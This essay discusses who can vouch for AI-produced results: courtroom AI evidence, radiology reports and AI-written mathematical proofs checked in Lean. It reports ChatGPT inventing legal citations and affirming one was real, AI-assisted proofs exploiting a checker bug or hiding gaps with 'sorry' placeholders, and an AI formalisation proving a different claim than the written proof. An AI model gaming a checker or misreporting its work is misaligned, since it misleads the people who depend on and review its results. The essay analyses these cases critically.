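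By late 2026, Rule 707 was a long way from becoming law. The committee decided in May to consult technology experts before asking for further public comment. When it consulted them on 15 October, they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software output, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported on 3 November that officials were moving towards shelving the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. For now, the standard applies to AI evidence in federal courts mainly when a human expert relies on that evidence.

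### Answering for the result

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets authorship rules that many medical journals follow. Authors must have contributed substantially to the work, helped write or critically revise the article, and approved the final version. They must also agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes ensuring that any question about its accuracy or integrity is properly investigated and resolved. Since 2023, the rules have stated that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they can't be responsible for the work. Human authors are responsible for anything they submit that AI helped produce.

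An author can be accountable for all of a paper without knowing all of it. Hardwig's 99 physicists could have signed on these terms. The ICMJE expects authors to know which of their colleagues is responsible for each part, so that someone can answer questions about any of it. Koskinen argued that there may be no such person for a particular output of an opaque AI system. An author who used such a system can still promise to investigate a suspected error, but may not be able to find its cause.

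Courts hold lawyers to a similar promise. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research and had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. The other had signed the filing without checking it. Such fines have since become common. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia warned lawyers in June 2026 to expect sanctions if they "ghost cite" cases.

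Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the rule behind the New York fine, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that its claims are well founded to the best of their knowledge, after a reasonable inquiry. The fined lawyers broke the rule by not making this inquiry, although anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a few minutes. A federal committee was due to consider in October 2026 whether Rule 11 needed a separate certification about AI. Baker Botts reports that the committee's papers contained a recommendation against it, on the grounds that the existing rule already gives courts the tools they need.

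If the radiologist's signature means only that she will answer for the result, she doesn't need to have verified it. She can promise this honestly if she intends to keep the promise and is able to, which means being reachable, willing to look into a complaint and correct the report, and able to pay compensation or insured against it. This is the easiest of the four claims to make for someone who can't verify the estimate. It fits any view on which an AI can't be responsible, including the instrument view and most versions of the view that AI can be an authority. It conflicts only with the view that AI can be a testifier in the full sense, because the AI could then answer for its own claims.

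Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, favour a division of this kind for science, reserving trust for people and organisations and speaking only of relying on AI models, so that it stays clear who is responsible. They discuss Katherine Hawley's account, on which trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Airline passengers can trust a pilot in this sense even if the pilot feels no goodwill towards them, because accepting the job commits the pilot to flying them safely. A radiologist who signs an AI result also takes on a commitment, which the family doctor can trust her to meet. She can commit to investigating errors but, unlike the pilot, who can fly the plane, she can't sensibly commit to the accuracy of an estimate that she has no way to check.

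### Whether someone to blame is a reason to believe

The obvious objection to this kind of signature is that it identifies someone to blame but gives no reason to believe the result. A hospital could pay someone with no medical training to take the blame for every AI reading, and the readings would be no more likely to be correct.

The usual reply is that liability gives signatories a motive to check. How strong the motive is depends on several things. Let *e* be the chance that the AI's result is wrong, *d* the share of such errors that a check would catch, *q* the chance that an uncaught error leads to a penalty, and *L* the cost of the penalty to the signatory. A check then saves the signatory, on average,

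*e* × *d* × *q* × *L*.

Suppose the AI is wrong about 5% of nodules, a careful look catches 60% of those errors, one uncaught error in ten leads to a penalty, and a penalty costs the radiologist $100,000. Checking saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $300 per scan. If it takes ten minutes of her time, worth perhaps $50, even a purely selfish radiologist would check. A family doctor who knows this has some reason to believe a signed report. But if the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, checking saves the radiologist only $30, which is less than her time is worth. Most radiologists also care about their patients, so they may check anyway.

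For the 12% risk estimate, the argument mostly fails. The radiologist can't catch an error by looking at the scan, so *d* and the saving are both zero, even if the penalty is ten times as high. An error is also unlikely to lead to a penalty, because a 12% risk is compatible with the patient either developing cancer or staying healthy.

Liability can still give a radiologist a reason to check the AI system, even if it doesn't give her one to check each result. She could find out whether anyone has validated the system in patients like hers, and refuse to sign for its estimates if nobody has. If this takes ten hours of her time, worth $3,000, and she then signs 3,000 reports, it costs a dollar a report. But liability gives her this reason only if someone would eventually notice that the estimates are wrong, which requires the hospital to follow many patients for years. Without such an audit,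 she would face almost the same risk of a penalty whether or not she had checked the system.

Liability can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. A radiologist who knows this has a motive to agree with the AI when it flags something, whether or not she has checked. Insurance also weakens her motive to check, because it reduces what a penalty costs her. And if her employer requires her to sign every report, the family doctor can't infer from her signature that she is confident in the result.

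This gives some support to making the hospital and the developer answer for the 12%. They have, or could collect, the records of thousands of patients, so they can find errors that no radiologist could see in one scan. They can also replace or withdraw the system. The radiologist would still answer for what she could have noticed, for example that the system had mixed up two patients' scans, or that its developer had tested it only on smokers and this patient had never smoked.

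A single signature under the whole report hides these differences. The radiologist could instead write that she examined the scan and found a 9-millimetre nodule, and that a named version of the system estimated the risk at 12%. She could add which patients the system was validated on and that she could not verify the estimate herself. With these two or three extra sentences, the family doctor would know which result to ask her about and which to raise with the people who tested the system.

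## A test case: signing for a mathematical proof found by AI

The radiologist can't check a 12% risk of cancer by looking more closely at the scan. A mathematician who receives a proof seems better off, because a proof should contain every reason for believing its conclusion. Anyone with enough training and time can read it and stop depending on its author. But AI systems now write proofs hundreds of pages long, and mathematicians have begun to rely on another program to check them.

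### Mathematicians who rely on each other

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that even mathematicians depend on testimony. His example was Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which dates from 1916. It concerns functions of the form

*f*(*z*) = *z* + *a*₂*z*² + *a*₃*z*³ + …

that never take the same value twice inside the unit circle. The conjecture is that the size of *a*ₙ is never more than *n*.

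In 1984 de Branges reduced the conjecture to an inequality that he could not prove. He asked Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue University, to check particular cases by computer. Gautschi telephoned Richard Askey, a specialist in the functions involved, who recognised that the inequality followed from a theorem he and George Gasper had published in 1976. Many mathematicians still doubted de Branges, who had made mistaken claims before, until members of a seminar in Leningrad worked through the argument and confirmed it.

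De Branges relied on Askey, and most other mathematicians relied on the seminar. But they didn't have to for long, because others soon published shorter versions of the proof, and a well-trained student can now follow all of it. By contrast, none of Hardwig's 99 physicists could have repeated their experiment alone.

### The computer as an authority

The four-colour theorem was harder to take over in this way. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them, which took more than 1,000 hours.

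Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that mathematicians who accept the four-color theorem have changed what they mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it, but nobody could go through the computer's part of this one. He imagines Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon. At first they check his proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they accept "Simon says" as a sufficient reason. Tymoczko thinks an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. That evidence is empirical, so on his view the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment.

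Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only how people find out that it is a proof, and that a new way of finding out doesn't change what a proof is. This seems right about the word "proof", but it doesn't answer Tymoczko's point about knowledge, since a mathematician who can't survey the proof still needs a reason to believe it exists.

Burge (1998), in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, denies that the reason for believing a computer's result has to be empirical. He holds that people may accept an intelligible message that purports to be true unless they have grounds for doubt. They have to look at the printout, but this only gives them access to the message, much as a student has to look at a page to read a proof. Intelligible output is also a sign of a rational source, or of something that rational people built, so believing the result is a lot like believing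 testimony.

Mathematicians who defend the four-colour theorem tend to mention that others have rerun the calculation, which fits Tymoczko's account better than Burge's. Burge could say that these mathematicians are only answering doubts. Language models can write fluent proofs that are wrong, so even on Burge's view, the reader of an AI's proof needs a further reason to believe it.

### How a proof assistant works

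A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. They write a definition, such as "*n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*".
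2. They write the statement, which is that for all *m* and *n*, if *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even.
3. They, or an AI system, write a proof. If *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, then *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).
4. Lean expands this into a full derivation, in which every step applies a fixed rule of logic or something already proved.
5. A fairly small program, the kernel, checks each step. If the author had written *a* + *b* + 1 by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

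The rest of Lean, including the tools that help people write proofs, can have many faults without doing any harm. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel will reject any invalid proof a faulty tool produces. The kernel applies the same rules to proofs from an AI system, so the system's record, its honesty and its maker's interests no longer matter.

This partly answers Tymoczko, because people can survey the program that checks the derivation even though nobody can survey the whole derivation. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner checked a proof of the four-colour theorem with another proof assistant, Coq, in 2005.

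### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, that exploited a bug in the kernel. (The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1.) The developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted.

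*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from such bugs that Lean cannot end the need for trust, and that there are so many machine-generated proofs that most flaws are bound to go undetected. The first claim is correct, but the second goes well beyond the evidence, because Kumar's trick was easy to find. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online essay, reports that anyone who reviewed the disproof could see it was a cheat, though its author has bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny.

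The bet has some basis, because a person who writes a proof in good faith is unlikely to hit on an obscure bug by accident. An AI system that makes thousands of attempts, and stops when the kernel accepts one, is more likely to. Running a second, independently written checker helps, but as with two chatbots, agreement between checkers is worth less if they share errors. The checker nanoda did not share the July bug, but later release notes from Lean describe another bug with which both programs accepted a false proof.

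A cruder problem is that a Lean file can contain a placeholder, "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs for relying on such placeholders. Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, so a reader who checks that list will catch this.

### When the formal statement is the wrong one

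A more common risk is that the kernel correctly checks a proof of something nobody meant to claim. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes a project on prime numbers that needed an inequality containing *n*^(3/2). In the Lean version, 3 and 2 were natural numbers, and Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so 3/2 meant 1 and *n*^(3/2) meant *n*. For *n* = 100, the Lean version gives 100 instead of the intended 1,000. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, quickly proved the wrong inequality, and Lean accepted the proof.

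Tao, a mathematician who has promoted Lean, thinks he probably did not read an AI's translation of the inequality carefully enough. He points out that a person might have noticed the result was suspiciously easy to prove. He also thinks the mistake would have been discovered once somebody tried to use the inequality. That is reassuring for a minor step but not for a project's final theorem, because no later step depends on it.

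A formal statement can also be true but empty. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a theorem about a class of functions whose only member turned out to be the zero function. Lean accepted it, but a human reviewer caught the problem.

This leaves people with a much smaller job than checking the proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) comes with 1,945,081 lines of Lean, which nobody is going to read. Its authors take responsibility for the definitions, the theorem and the claim that the formal version means what they say it means. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the code, and an author of the original mathematical paper helped audit the formal statement and every definition it used.

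### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer is no. According to OpenAI, a smooth force can make a fluid at rest reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

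The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a result that needs an outside force solves the official problem. Reading the problem settles this, though Lean can't. The problem has four versions, and the two that OpenAI claims to have established, C and D, allow a force. Translating them into Lean still takes care. Morrison (2025) found problems with an earlier public attempt by other people to state the problem in Lean.

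Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans".

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. They give a small example of how this can happen. Someone wants to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. When they asked a chatbot to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the proof of a true theorem even though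 the written argument was still wrong.

Something similar happened in OpenAI's proof. In one lemma, the written paper estimates a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both the estimate and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

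They also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical language faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out a specialist reading one formal statement and seeing that it means what it should.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So there is good reason to believe the theorem, but noticeably less reason to believe every lemma in the paper, which matters to anyone who wants to use one.

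### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

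OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a statement. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the issues in an internal audit.

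Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that Lean has not checked. The results are slow to read, and in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

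Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that number strongly affects how likely an unchecked result is to be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of them, and that for 2% of the other 3,700 it wrote a false proof good enough to pass the company's selection. Then 74 of the 374 results, about one in five, would be false. The number of failures makes no difference to a result that has a Lean proof and a correct formal statement.

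### What a mathematician could sign

If a mathematician wants to build on one of these results in a paper under her own name, what she can honestly tell her readers depends on what she has done.

| What she has done | What she can say |
|---|---|
| Read only the summary of a manuscript without a Lean proof | "An AI produced this, and I don't know whether it is right" |
| Followed the written proof | "I know that this is true" |
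| Run Lean but not examined the formal statement | "Lean accepts this file" |
| Run Lean and checked the statement, definitions and assumptions | "This theorem is true, though I may not understand why" |

In the first case, she can't vouch for the reliability of the process instead, since nobody has published an error rate for the unchecked manuscripts. She could state the result as an assumption and prove what follows from it, as mathematicians have long done with unproved conjectures.

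In the last case, her position is much better than the radiologist's. She vouches for the process that checked the proof, but she knows for herself what the theorem means, and her readers can run the same check. If they ask why the theorem is true, she may have no answer. She could sign for the Navier–Stokes theorem in this way once she had compared the formal statement with version C or D, but she would have to read the 166-page paper before signing for it.

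Some people already sign with this much care. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) lists everything a reader has to trust, including the kernel, two results from other papers, 25 programs that run outside the kernel, and a formal statement with four short definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory of subatomic forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem and said they were satisfied. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI chose the physicists, but the Lean code is public, so other specialists can check the match themselves.

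Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, was equally frank in November, when he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he wrote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", and nobody outside his team had yet reported checking that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, however, says that specialists had certified the proof. Until it is clear what they certified, a careful mathematician should check the statement herself before signing, which should take far less time than reading the proof.

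### Why most findings have no such checker

The kernel can check a proof because everything that makes the proof valid is in the file. Most claims outside mathematics can't be fully checked this way. Suppose that in a trial, 50 of 1,000 patients given a new drug die, compared with 80 of 1,000 given a placebo. A proof assistant could confirm that the researchers did the statistics correctly, but not that the patients took the pills, that the clinics recorded every death, or that nobody steered the healthier patients towards the drug. These would be assumptions in the formal statement, and a reader would have to trust the people who ran the trial about each of them.

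Even the Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations rather than water itself. OpenAI notes that no real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the proof shows that the equations fail to describe fluids in some extreme conditions. Experiments determine how well they work in ordinary conditions. Physicists likewise relied on Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically sound, because its predictions matched their measurements.

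AlphaFold2 passed a blind test that is about as close as an empirical science has come to a mechanical check, but passing it only gives us more reason to expect the next prediction to be right. The radiologist has less to rely on, because no program can use a scan to check what will happen in her patient's body over the next six years.
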